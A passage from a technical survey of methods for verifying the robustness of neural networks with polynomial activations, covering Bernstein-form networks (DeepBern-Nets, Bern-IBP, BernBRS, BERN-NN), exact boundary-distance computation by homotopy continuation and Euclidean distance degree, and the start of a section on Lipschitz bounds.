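General-purpose verifiers now also address this problem. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the same outer loop as VPN's, but with line bounds in place of the convexified margin. α,β-CROWN includes the search method Shi and colleagues developed for general nonlinearities.

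The best evidence on how well this works for polynomials comes from Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They tested five verifiers on 22 networks with one hidden layer and activation tᵈ, with up to 100 inputs and degrees from 2 to 22. To make the instances difficult, they picked a point on the decision boundary, moved 0.02 away from it, and chose a box that stopped just short of the boundary. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the 22 instances, NeuralSAT proved 11, and PyRAT proved none. Marabou and nnenum returned errors.

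In a separate test of α,β-CROWN, Troxell and colleagues varied one property at a time, with five instances per setting and a limit of 300 seconds:

| Degree | Distance from box to boundary point | Proved, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 0.005 | 5 at every degree tested |
| 18 | 0.005 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 3 |
| 22 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Changing the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or the number of hidden units from 50 to 500, caused no failures. In every setting, successful proofs took less than 10 seconds on average, and all other attempts timed out. This suggests that here, too, the early bounds decide most instances and a long search adds little.

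The polynomial instances are not all provably robust, despite the paper's title. Troxell and colleagues used a numerical search from 50 random starting points to check that each box missed the decision boundary, but this search could overlook a crossing. Some of the instances that timed out might therefore have no robustness proof.

They did not include VPN, although its method would fit these networks well. The Hessian of a layer of powers is also a sum of outer products, one per hidden unit, so the power method would work without storing the matrix. With a single hidden layer, interval errors could not build up over successive steps, but the intervals for the powers would still become wide at high degrees.

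## Activations written in Bernstein form

The verifiers described so far look for tight bounds on an already trained network. Khedr and Shoukry instead put the activations in Bernstein form before training, so that bounding each neuron takes little computation, though errors still build up between layers.

### Coefficients that bound the polynomial

On an interval [l, u], the Bernstein basis of degree n consists of the n + 1 polynomials

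bₖ(t) = (n choose k) (t − l)ᵏ (u − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (u − l)ⁿ

for k = 0, …, n. Every polynomial of degree at most n equals exactly one combination

p(t) = c₀b₀(t) + c₁b₁(t) + … + cₙbₙ(t)

The numbers cₖ are its Bernstein coefficients, and they depend on the interval as well as on p.

On [l, u], the basis polynomials are nonnegative and sum to 1. p(t) is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and so lies between the smallest and the largest of them. This property is called range enclosure. The first and last coefficients equal p(l) and p(u), so the bounds are exact if those two coefficients are the smallest and the largest.

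The degree-2 Bernstein coefficients of t² on [−1, 1] are (1, −1, 1), so its values lie between −1 and 1. The true range is [0, 1], so the upper bound is exact and the lower bound is too low.

The remedy is subdivision, a way to get the coefficients on part of the interval from those on the whole. To cut at the midpoint, average neighboring coefficients and repeat until one number is left:

- 1, −1, 1
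- 0, 0
- 0

The first entries of the rows, read downward, are the coefficients on the left half, (1, 0, 0), and the last entries, read upward, are those on the right half, (0, 0, 1). The coefficients on each half now give the exact range, [0, 1]. A cut elsewhere uses averages weighted by its position, and two cuts give the coefficients on any smaller interval. This takes about n² operations.

On an interval [l, u], t² has the Bernstein coefficients l², lu and u², and the smallest and largest of these bound its range. The bounds are exact if the interval doesn't contain zero. If it does, the lower bound is too low by −lu. This error is at most (u − l)²/4, which is also the largest gap between t² and its secant on the interval.

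Khedr and Shoukry give a cubic example, t³ + t² − t + 1 on [0, 1]. Its Bernstein coefficients are 1, ⅔, ⅔ and 2, so it lies between ⅔ and 2. Its true range is about [0.81, 2], while interval arithmetic on the four terms gives [0, 3]. On the smaller interval [0.6, 0.8], subdivision gives the exact range, [0.976, 1.352].

### How DeepBern-Nets are trained

A DeepBern-Net is an ordinary layered network in which every neuron has its own activation in Bernstein form. The user chooses the degree, and training adjusts the coefficients along with the weights.

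Each activation needs an interval [l, u] that contains every value its neuron can receive. Khedr and Shoukry assume that the inputs have known limits, such as 0 and 1 for pixels. At every training step they carry these limits through the network, using interval arithmetic for the linear layers and the smallest and largest coefficient for each activation. They store the intervals and use them whenever the network runs. If a weight changes, the interval changes too, and the activation's curve stretches or shrinks to fit it. Computing the intervals adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time, depending on the size of the network and the degree.

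High-degree polynomial activations usually make training unstable because their slopes can be enormous. The slope of t⁶ at t = 3 is 1,458, and backpropagation multiplies such slopes across layers. Khedr and Shoukry prove that a Bernstein activation's slope is at most 2n times its largest coefficient in absolute value. Their proof leaves out a factor of 1/(u − l), however. A straight line that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 0.1 has slope 10, while their formula allows at most 2. The correct bound is

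|slope| ≤ 2n · max |cₖ| / (u − l)

so the published version is safe only for intervals of width at least 1.

The corrected bound still explains why training is more stable. With coefficients between −1 and 1, a degree-6 activation on [−3, 3] has a slope of at most 2. Writing t⁶ in Bernstein form doesn't make it less steep, but its coefficients on this interval are ±729, and training that starts from small coefficients is unlikely to reach values that large. Khedr and Shoukry also suggest penalizing large coefficients. The derivative of the activation's output with respect to each coefficient is at most 1.

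The bound applies to each activation separately, so large weights or very narrow intervals can still make gradients explode. Later papers still present stable training as a main advantage of these networks. One of them, *Bern2Edge* (2026), compresses larger networks into Bernstein networks for small devices.

### Bern-IBP

Bern-IBP is interval bound propagation with a better rule for the activations. To bound the network on a small box around an image, it goes through the layers in order:

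1. At a linear or convolutional layer, it uses ordinary interval arithmetic.
2. At an activation, it subdivides the stored interval down to the values the neuron can take on this box, and computes the new coefficients.
3. The smallest and largest of these coefficients become the limits for the next layer.

As in ordinary interval bound propagation, the correct class's lower limit minus the rival's upper limit then bounds the margin.

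Bern-IBP is sound but incomplete. It returns either "proved" or "unknown", and it never splits the input box or searches for a counterexample. One could use it inside branch and bound, but splitting the input box would rarely help on images.

Most of the remaining error comes from the linear layers, where interval arithmetic still treats the neurons as unrelated. In the earlier example t₁² + t₂², with t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − x₂, intervals gave an upper bound of 8 instead of 4. The bound on each square is already exact, so a better method for bounding single squares would not help.

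The final subtraction loses accuracy in the same way. Suppose a hidden neuron's output y lies between 0 and 1, and the two scores are 3y + 1 and 2y. The first is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, so subtracting these bounds gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin. But the margin is y + 1, which is never below 1. A verifier can avoid this loss with little extra computation by combining the last linear layer with the subtraction.

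### How much Bern-IBP certifies

Khedr and Shoukry compared Bern-IBP with ordinary interval bounds, which don't use the Bernstein structure. The table shows the average lower bound on the margin for digit classifiers with activations of increasing degree.

| Degree | Intervals, radius 0.001 | Bern-IBP, radius 0.001 | Intervals, radius 0.01 | Bern-IBP, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 6.44 | −23.75 | 0.33 |
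| 3 | −31.35 | 6.91 | −145.5 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −109.5 | 6.75 | −1,780 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −410.4 | 6.94 | −2.65 × 10³¹ | 2.67 |
| 6 | −2,430 | 7.05 | overflow | 1.13 |

Ordinary interval arithmetic is a very weak baseline. If you bound t² on [−1, 1] by bounding the factors of each Bernstein basis polynomial separately and multiplying the results, you get [−2, 2], which is wider than the [−1, 1] given by the coefficients. The next layer raises this overly wide interval to a high power, and after a few layers the bounds overflow. Bern-IBP avoids this, but its bounds aren't always tight. At radius 0.1, its average bound for the degree-3 network was −104.

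In their main test, Khedr and Shoukry trained convolutional networks on adversarial examples and measured certified accuracy. With ordinary intervals, certified accuracy was 0% in every row of the results table for this test.

| Dataset and degree | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius | Bern-IBP | Upper bound from attacks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 190,426 | 97.2 | 0.01 | 88.7 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
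| | | | 0.03 | 72.1 | 92.5 | 1.4 |
| | | | 0.1 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, degree 2 | 905,882 | 97.1 | 0.01 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 2.1 |
| | | | 0.03 | 56.5 | 90.6 | 2.1 |
| | | | 0.1 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 6 | 258,626 | 46.8 | 1/255 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 1.8 |
| | | | 2/255 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 1,235,994 | 54.7 | 1/255 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 4.5 |
| | | | 2/255 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 4.3 |

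*Accuracies in percent.*

These are good results for a method that makes one pass through the network. On the digits at radius 0.01, the better network is within about 7 points of the upper bound. In other rows the gap is over 20 points, and at radius 0.03 the degree-2 network leaves 34% of the images undecided. VPN usually came within about two points of its upper bound, but on different networks and with far more time per image. The CIFAR-10 classifiers also get roughly half of the unperturbed photographs wrong.

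Some of the figures rise with the radius, which is impossible for a single network. For example, the degree-2 digit classifier goes from 56.5% at radius 0.03 to 72.4% at radius 0.1. The larger box contains the smaller one, so a network that is robust on the larger box is also robust on the smaller one. Subdivided coefficients are averages of the old ones, so Bern-IBP can never give tighter bounds on a larger box.

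So each radius probably has its own network, trained against attacks of that size. Khedr and Shoukry don't mention this, and they give only one clean accuracy per architecture. If so, the rows for one architecture don't show how a single network's performance declines as perturbations grow, and the clean accuracy may not apply to every row.

Khedr and Shoukry also put the Bern-IBP bounds into the training loss and compared the resulting networks with ReLU networks. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) used DeepBern-Nets to search for dangerous behavior in control software. A program with k branches per cycle can take kᴴ paths over H cycles, far too many to simulate. *RampoNN* models the physical system as a DeepBern-Net, bounds how close each group of paths comes to violating the safety rule, and discards the groups that are provably safe. This cut the time needed to find a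 violation by up to 98%. The proofs rely on a known limit on the error between the network and the real system.

### Which inputs lead to a given output

A verifier normally starts from a set of inputs and bounds the outputs. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) instead start from a set of outputs and look for the inputs that lead there, called the backward reachable set. If those outputs are the ones that violate a property, verifying the property means checking whether the backward reachable set is empty.

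The exact set can have a very complicated shape, so BernBRS computes an inner and an outer approximation. Every input in the inner set provably leads to the target, and every input outside the outer set provably doesn't. Inputs between the two remain undecided.

For example, t² on [−1, 1] meets the target t² ≤ ¼ exactly when t is in [−½, ½]. If we split the interval at zero, t² lies between the parallel lines t − ¼ and t on the right half.

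- Where the upper line is at most ¼, so is t². This puts 0 ≤ t ≤ ¼ in the inner set.
- Where the lower line is above ¼, so is t². This excludes t > ½ from the outer set.

The left half is a mirror image, so the inner set is [−¼, ¼] and the outer set is [−½, ½].

BernBRS can also work backward from the target. If a neuron's Bernstein coefficients increase, its activation is increasing, so a limit on its output gives a limit on its input. In the example, t² ≤ ¼ means t ≤ ½ on the right half. The output is at most ¼ on all of [0, ½], so BernBRS can accept the whole piece, and the answer is exact apart from rounding. In a network with many neurons, each neuron constrains the others only loosely, and much of the box usually stays undecided.

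To bound a whole network, BernBRS encloses each activation between two parallel lines, then propagates the lines back to the input as CROWN does. The lines have the slope of the secant, and the Bernstein coefficients determine how far apart they must be. Because the lines in each pair are parallel, the upper and lower bounds on the network's output differ by a constant, which is the sum of one contribution per neuron. BernBRS can therefore identify exactly which neurons cause the most uncertainty.

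Halving a neuron's interval divides the distance between its lines by about four, so it should remove about three quarters of that neuron's contribution. BernBRS compares this with the estimated benefit of splitting an input and makes the better split. It usually splits an input when the network has few of them, and tends to split a neuron when there are hundreds of inputs.

BernBRS can also split many neurons at once. A neuron that sums hundreds of inputs almost never comes near the limits of its interval, because every input would have to be at its worst value simultaneously. For 1,024 inputs and random Gaussian weights, all but about 0.006% of the box falls in the middle 9% of the interval. BernBRS separates this middle part from the two tails. Doing so independently for p neurons would create 3ᵖ pieces, so it splits the second neuron only within the middle part of the first, and so on.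 This creates at most 2p + 1 pieces, or 201 for 100 neurons.

### Width, depth and the missing competition

Albool and Shoukry first tested BernBRS on random networks with two inputs, where they could compute the true set on a fine grid. In 859 runs, neither approximation was wrong at any point they checked.

They then trained image classifiers of degree 9 with up to 2.3 million parameters. For a box around a test image, they defined the true set as the points where the margin exceeds its median over the box, so the set contained about half of the box. They measured the inner ratio, which is the share of the true set that the inner set covers, for networks trained with two methods. The first method limits the slopes of the activations and makes every activation increasing. The second, certified training, puts interval bounds into the loss.

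| Dataset | Training method | Width 100 | Width 300 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | limited slopes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| MNIST | certified training | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | limited slopes | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | certified training | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | limited slopes | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | certified training | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

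*Average inner ratio over three images, for four hidden layers and radius 8/255.*

BernBRS can process the largest networks in under three minutes, but it finds almost nothing for those with certified training. Width may not be the only reason, because Albool and Shoukry also used a smaller training radius for the wider networks. It was at most 0.001 at width 500, compared with 0.004 to 0.01 at width 100, while the test radius was about 0.031. The networks with limited slopes are a fairer test of the effect of width, and their results decline moderately as width increases.

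Depth matters less over the range tested. With limited slopes, at width 100 and radius 0.02, going from two to four layers lowered the inner ratio from 0.73–0.84 to 0.61–0.77. With certified training, the ratio on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45.

No existing tool for this task supports Bernstein activations, so Albool and Shoukry built a baseline. They adapted a backward method that uses CROWN's linear bounds and splits only the inputs, and ran it for about as long as BernBRS. The baseline found no inner set in any of the 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them. This is unsurprising because splitting inputs achieves little on images. The comparison shows that splitting neurons helps a great deal, but it doesn't show how BernBRS compares with the best methods for ReLU networks.

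A high inner ratio also does not prove robustness, because the ratio measures volume and adversarial examples can occupy a tiny part of a box. If BernBRS proves that 85% of the box has a high margin, the other 15% may still contain adversarial examples.

Two case studies use Bernstein networks to model other systems. In one, the network combines a trained controller for a simulated running robot with a linear approximation of the robot's motion over 20 steps. BernBRS identifies starting states from which the robot falls over in this model, but the result isn't guaranteed to hold in the simulator, let alone for a real robot.

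In the other, Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In each of 43 sentences, they let the numerical representation of one word vary within a box around its original value. The boxes contained 6,321 candidate words, and BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the Bernstein network's answer unchanged. TinyBERT's answer also stayed the same for all 6,321. The agreement is encouraging, but since none of the words changed TinyBERT's answer, the test couldn't show whether BernBRS would have missed one that did.

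### Bernstein polynomials around a ReLU

Bernstein polynomials can also help to verify ReLU networks. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) encloses each ReLU between two polynomials instead of two lines.

The Bernstein coefficients of the upper polynomial on [l, u] are the ReLU's values at equally spaced points. For degree 2 on [−1, 1], the points are −1, 0 and 1, the coefficients are (0, 0, 1), and the polynomial is (1 + t)²/4. It never falls below the ReLU. The largest gap is ¼, at t = 0, so subtracting ¼ gives a lower polynomial.

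Higher-degree polynomials give tighter bounds. On the interval [−6, 10], the area between the two polynomials is 37.5 for degree 2, 28.1 for degree 3 and 16.9 for degree 8. The triangle described earlier has an area of 30, so degree 2 is looser than the triangle and degree 3 is only slightly tighter. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues give the triangle's area as 80, but that is the area between the secant and the line y = 0, which leaves out the triangle's other lower bound, y ≥ t. A method like CROWN, which must use a single lower line, has an area of at least 48.

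BERN-NN then substitutes these polynomials into one another, giving each neuron an upper and a lower polynomial in the network's inputs. This keeps the dependence between neurons that Bern-IBP discards. For t₁² + t₂², the same arithmetic would produce the Bernstein coefficients of 2x₁² + 2x₂², and the largest of these equals the true maximum, 4.

The number of coefficients limits BERN-NN to networks with few inputs. If it approximates each ReLU with a degree-2 polynomial, three hidden layers produce polynomials of degree 8 in each input, and it stores a coefficient for every combination of powers. That makes 9⁴ = 6,561 coefficients per polynomial for four inputs, and about 3.5 billion for ten. BERN-NN can substitute lower-degree polynomials every few layers, but even at degree 1 a 784-pixel image would need 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients. DeepBern-Nets avoid this problem because each activation has only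 one input.

BERN-NN works well for small controllers. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues tested it on six control benchmarks with two to four inputs and measured the volume between the upper and lower bounds on the output. BERN-NN had the smallest volume on five of the six. On the largest network, with two layers of 100 neurons, its volume was 36, compared with 78 for α-CROWN (line bounds with optimized slopes), but it took 42 seconds and α-CROWN took 4. It was faster than α-CROWN on the five smaller networks. Neither method split the input or the neurons in these tests, although α-CROWN's line bounds are designed for use in a search that does. A successor by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, *BERN-NN-IBF*, uses an implicit form of the Bernstein coefficients and faster tensor operations.

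## Exact distance to a polynomial decision boundary

The verifiers described so far take a fixed perturbation budget and try to prove that the margin stays positive within it. Alexandr and colleagues instead compute the distance from the input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. The network is robust for every budget below this distance and for none above it, so one calculation covers all budgets, while VPN has to run again for each one. But their method has to find every solution to a system of polynomial equations, and there can be an enormous number of solutions.

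### The equations for the nearest point

Let ξ be the input and g(x) the margin between its class and one rival. The two classes tie where g(x) = 0. At the nearest such point x, the line from ξ must meet the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise one could slide along the boundary and get closer. The gradient ∇g is also perpendicular to the boundary, so x − ξ is a multiple of it:

x − ξ = λ∇g(x)

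g(x) = 0

With n inputs, these are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, the coordinates of x and the number λ. The solutions, called critical points, include the nearest point, but also farthest points, other local optima and points with complex coordinates. Once it has all of them, the verifier discards the complex ones and picks the closest of the rest.

For example, let the correct class have the constant score 4 and the rival the score x₁² + (2x₂)². The boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4. For the input (1, 0), the first line of the system becomes

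(1 + 2λ)x₁ = 1 and (1 + 8λ)x₂ = 0

Either x₂ = 0, which gives the points (2, 0) and (−2, 0), or λ = −⅛, which gives (4/3, ±√5/3). The first two points are at distances 1 and 3 from the input, and the last two are both at distance 0.82. The network is therefore robust up to a radius of 0.82.

With more than two classes, a third class might score higher than both of the tied ones at x, in which case x isn't on the classifier's real decision boundary. Ruling this out directly would take an extra constraint for every other class, but Alexandr and colleagues prove that these constraints are unnecessary. Let x be the closest point to ξ where the correct class ties with any rival. Suppose a third class scores higher than both at x. The correct class scores higher than the third class at ξ and lower at x, so the two must tie somewhere on the line between. That tie is closer to ξ, which contradicts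 the choice of x. So it is enough to solve the small system once per rival and keep the smallest distance.

### Following solutions from an easy system

Homotopy continuation solves a hard system F by starting from an easy system G whose solutions are known, and gradually turning G into F:

H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z)

Here z stands for all the unknowns, t goes from 0 to 1, and γ is a random complex number. As t increases, each solution of G traces a path. At every step, the solver uses the path's direction to estimate where the solution will move, then corrects the estimate with Newton's method. Alexandr and colleagues illustrate this with the equation x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0. They start from x³ − 1 = 0, whose solutions are the three cube roots of 1, and follow these to 2 and 1 ± √3i.

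The paths have to run through the complex numbers because real solutions can meet and disappear. The equation x² = s has two real solutions for s = 1 and none for s = −1, but it has two complex solutions in both cases. With probability one, the random γ keeps the paths from colliding before their endpoints. If G has enough solutions, the paths then reach every isolated solution of F.

### Counting critical points

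The number of complex critical points for a typical input is the boundary's Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree. Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013), in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*, introduced it as a measure of how hard the nearest-point problem is. Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, call it a good indicator of the time needed for an exact solution. A flat boundary has ED degree 1, since there is only one perpendicular from a point to a plane. A generic boundary of degree D in n dimensions, meaning one with almost any choice of coefficients, has ED degree

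D · (1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹)

For D = 2 every term in the bracket is 1, so the count is 2n. One can check this by rotating the coordinates until the margin has no cross terms:

g(x) = c + Σ (σᵢxᵢ² + bᵢxᵢ)

The equations for the nearest point then separate, and each coordinate depends only on λ:

xᵢ = (ξᵢ + λbᵢ) / (1 − 2λσᵢ)

Substituting these into g(x) = 0 leaves one equation in λ. Its denominators are the squares of the n factors 1 − 2λσᵢ, and clearing them gives a polynomial of degree 2n in λ. Each root gives one critical point.

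A network with one layer of square activations is therefore easy to verify even on a 784-pixel image, because the verifier only has to find the right λ among at most 1,568 candidates. This fits the earlier result that optimizing a single quadratic over a ball takes polynomial time.

At degree 3, however, the formula gives 3(2ⁿ − 1), which is 765 for eight inputs and about 3 × 10²³⁶ for 784.

### Wide networks and bottlenecks

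For a network with one hidden layer of h units and activation tᵈ, Alexandr and colleagues show that the generic formula holds with D = d and n replaced by the smaller of n and h. If h is smaller, the scores depend on only h directions in the input space, so the nearest boundary point lies in those directions from the input. A cubic network with 784 inputs and 10 hidden units has 3,069 critical points, the same number as with 10 inputs, but one with 25 hidden units has about 100 million.

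If all s hidden layers are at least as wide as the input, the count is the same as for a generic boundary of degree D = dˢ. It is much lower if every layer after the first has width 1. The first layer then computes a polynomial P(x), and the later layers depend on x only through P(x). The boundary therefore splits into dˢ⁻¹ separate surfaces on which P is constant, and finding the distance to each is only as hard as finding the distance to the boundary of a shallow network.

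No formula is known for the widths in between, so Alexandr and colleagues computed some small cases:

| Inputs | Hidden widths | Activation | ED degree | If later layers had width 1 | If all layers were wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | t² | 36 | 12 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | t² | 64 | 16 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | t² | 128 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | t² | 260 | 20 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | t² | 168 | 24 | 456 |
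| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | t² | 328 | 24 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | t³ | 333 | 63 | 657 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | t³ | 81 | – | 657 |

The last two rows show that the position of the narrow layer matters. If the first layer has only two units, the problem becomes two-dimensional, and 81 is the count for a generic plane curve of degree 9.

Alexandr and colleagues also consider attention modules, which language models use to combine information from different words. Without the usual softmax function, which isn't a polynomial, the outputs are cubic in the N numbers that describe the input. The generic count is then 45 for N = 4 and 3,069 for N = 10.

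Attention can only produce special cubics, though, so the true number of critical points may be lower. With a single word, the module multiplies a linear function of the input by a quadratic one. If there are no constant terms, the boundary consists of a plane and a quadratic cone, which together have 1 + (2N − 2) critical points. For N = 4, that gives 7, compared with 45 for a general cubic.

A finer estimate takes into account which terms a polynomial contains. Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock (2020), in *Euclidean distance degree and mixed volume*, prove that for otherwise generic coefficients the ED degree equals the mixed volume, a number that depends only on the list of terms. *The algebraic degree of sparse polynomial optimization* (2023) has similar results for sets defined by several equations. This finer estimate can still overestimate the count for attention, because the coefficients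 of an attention module also depend on each other.

### Real critical points and special cases

Most critical points are usually complex. For random networks with one very wide hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs n, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the ED degree grows like dⁿ. With one input, the expected number is exactly d/√(2d − 1), which is about 2.3 for degree 10. Having few real critical points doesn't make homotopy continuation faster, because the paths that end at them can't be identified in advance.

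The number of real critical points also depends on the input. In the ellipse example, the input (1, 0) has four. The input (3, 0) has only two, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The other two solutions are complex, (4, ±√3i), and their squared "distance" from the input is −2. Along the positive x-axis, the number drops from four to two at (1.5, 0).

The ED discriminant is the set of inputs where critical points merge. It separates regions of the input space with different numbers of real critical points, and Alexandr and colleagues suggest that it also separates easy inputs from hard ones. That seems right for a local search, which can get stuck in more places when there are more real critical points. But their algorithm follows the same number of paths on both sides of the discriminant and has trouble mainly close to it, where two solutions nearly coincide.

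A second discriminant describes the weights for which the ED degree drops. For quadratic boundaries, this happens if the matrix of the quadratic part has a zero or repeated eigenvalue, or if the boundary has a singular point, such as the point where two lines cross. In the plane, ellipses and hyperbolas have ED degree 4, parabolas 3, and circles and pairs of crossing lines 2.

Alexandr and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training loss that pushes the network toward such special weights. I doubt this would help much. The number of critical points drops only if the weights satisfy the condition exactly, and a nearly circular ellipse still has four. Quadratic boundaries are also the ones for which the distance is already easy to compute.

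### Sizes and running times

The experiments use tiny networks with eight inputs, one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units, two classes and activation t² or t³. Alexandr and colleagues tested 160 instances, each with a ball of radius 0.2 or 0.5. In half of them, they had trained the network to misclassify a point planted just inside the ball.

| Activation | Hidden units | ED degree | Seconds per instance |
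|---|---|---|---|
| t² | 6 | 12 | 0.04–0.05 |
| t² | 10 | 16 | 0.03 |
| t³ | 6 | 189 | 5.4–5.8 |
| t³ | 10 | 765 | 4.5–4.6 |

The verifier correctly rejected all 80 planted instances. It also found counterexamples for 34 of the other 80 and declared the remaining 46 robust.

The cubic networks with four times as many critical points took slightly less time, so the ED degree doesn't predict these running times. This may be because the solver is given a cubic in eight variables in both cases and follows a similar number of paths, many of which diverge to infinity for the smaller network. To benefit from the narrow layer, one would first have to rewrite the problem in six variables.

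### What path tracking guarantees

In exact arithmetic, homotopy continuation finds all isolated critical points with probability one. Real software takes finite steps with rounded numbers, and it can jump from one path to another where the two come close together. It may then find one solution twice and miss another. If the missed solution is the nearest point, the reported radius is too large and the verifier is unsound. Guillemot and Lairez (2024) note in *Validated Numerics for Algebraic Path Tracking* that the standard programs don't guarantee correct tracking.

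A final check can fix this. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020) describe one in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*. They put a small box around an approximate solution and apply an interval version of Newton's method to it. If the result lies inside the box, the box contains a true solution, and a second condition shows that there is only one. Their program can also prove that solutions are distinct and real.

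Certification gives a minimum number of solutions, and the ED degree gives a maximum. If the program certifies 765 distinct critical points for a cubic network with eight inputs and ten hidden units, none can be missing, because 765 is the maximum. Breiding and colleagues mention the distance from a point to a polynomial surface as one use of their method. Alexandr and colleagues use the same software package but don't describe this check. They treat a solution as real if its imaginary part is below a tolerance.

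The other option is to certify the whole path. Guillemot and Lairez do this with interval arithmetic, and their step counts are within an order of magnitude of those of uncertified programs. *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method* (2024) covers a broad class of polynomial systems, and *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) continues this work.

Perfect tracking still isn't enough if the nearest point is singular, because the gradient vanishes there and the equations can miss it. Draisma and colleagues give the example of the cardioid, a heart-shaped curve with a sharp cusp at the origin:

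(x² + y² + x)² = x² + y²

For the input (−½, 0), the nearest boundary point is the cusp, at distance 0.5. The only real critical point is the farthest boundary point, (−2, 0), at distance 1.5. A verifier that relied only on the critical-point equations would therefore report a radius three times the true distance. This error should be rare because generic networks have smooth boundaries, but a strict proof would have to rule out points where the margin and its gradient are both zero.

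### Balls and boxes

The method measures Euclidean distance, and Alexandr and colleagues leave the problem open for other distances. Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections use boxes. If a network is robust within a ball of radius r, it is also robust within the box that lets each of the n inputs change by up to r/√n, because the ball contains that box. For a 784-pixel image, this allows each pixel to change by only r/28.

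An exact method for boxes would have to look for critical points of the margin inside the box and on every face, edge and corner. For n inputs there are 3ⁿ of these pieces, or 6,561 when n is eight. The Euclidean radius can also be needlessly small for images, since the nearest boundary point may have pixel values below 0 or above 1.

### Comparison with the linear pieces of a ReLU network

The exact distance can also be computed for ReLU networks. The boundary is flat within each linear region, so the local problem has ED degree 1. If the perpendicular from the input lands outside the region, a small convex program finds the nearest point on that piece. Alexandr and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a ReLU network comes from the number of pieces and how they fit together, whereas a polynomial boundary is complicated even though it has only one piece.

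*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) uses the number of flat boundary pieces as a measure of a classifier's complexity. Each linear region contains at most one piece of the boundary between two given classes. For one hidden layer of h ReLUs, the number of regions is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients (h choose i) for i from 0 to n, which allows a rough comparison:

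| Inputs | Hidden units | Critical points, t² | Critical points, t³ | ReLU regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 189 | 64 |
| 8 | 10 | 16 | 765 | 1,013 |
| 8 | 100 | 16 | 765 | about 203 billion |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 3,069 | 1,024 |

Once a shallow polynomial network has as many hidden units as inputs, adding more hidden units doesn't increase the number of critical points, whereas the possible number of regions in a ReLU network keeps growing as units are added. By these counts, wide polynomial networks with few inputs look much easier to verify than comparable ReLU networks.

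But the polynomial figures hold for almost all weights, while the ReLU figures are maximums, and a trained network may be far below them. Training can also simplify the regions near the data, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proposes enlarging them.

A ReLU verifier can also ignore most of the linear regions. The method in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) grows a ball around the input, passing from one region to the next until the ball touches the decision boundary. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but the ball meets only a few regions if the boundary is close. Homotopy continuation can't stop early, because any unfinished path might lead to the nearest boundary point.

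## Lipschitz constants from sparse polynomial optimization

The verifiers described so far need a new proof for every input, but a single Lipschitz constant can certify thousands of inputs at once. Suppose a margin has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at the input z₀. If no coordinate moves by more than ε, the margin changes by at most Lε, so it stays positive whenever

m > Lε

The network is robust at z₀ if this holds for every rival class. Any upper bound on L can replace L.

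*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by maximizing a polynomial. LiPopt is for ReLU-like networks, not polynomial ones. Its polynomial comes from the network's gradient, and the variables include the derivatives of the activations, each between 0 and 1. A polynomial network of degree 2 or more has no finite global Lipschitz constant, only local ones, because its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow.

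### The gradient as a polynomial

If a linear function has weights a₁, …, aₙ and each input can change by at most ε, the output can change by up to ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function f in the maximum norm is therefore the largest value, over all inputs, of the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. To avoid the absolute values, one can multiply each partial derivative by a number vᵢ between −1 and 1 and maximize the sum over both the inputs and these numbers.

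By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over all paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the activation derivatives along the way. LiPopt replaces every derivative with a free variable s between 0 and 1. With one hidden layer, weights Wⱼᵢ and output weights cⱼ, this gives

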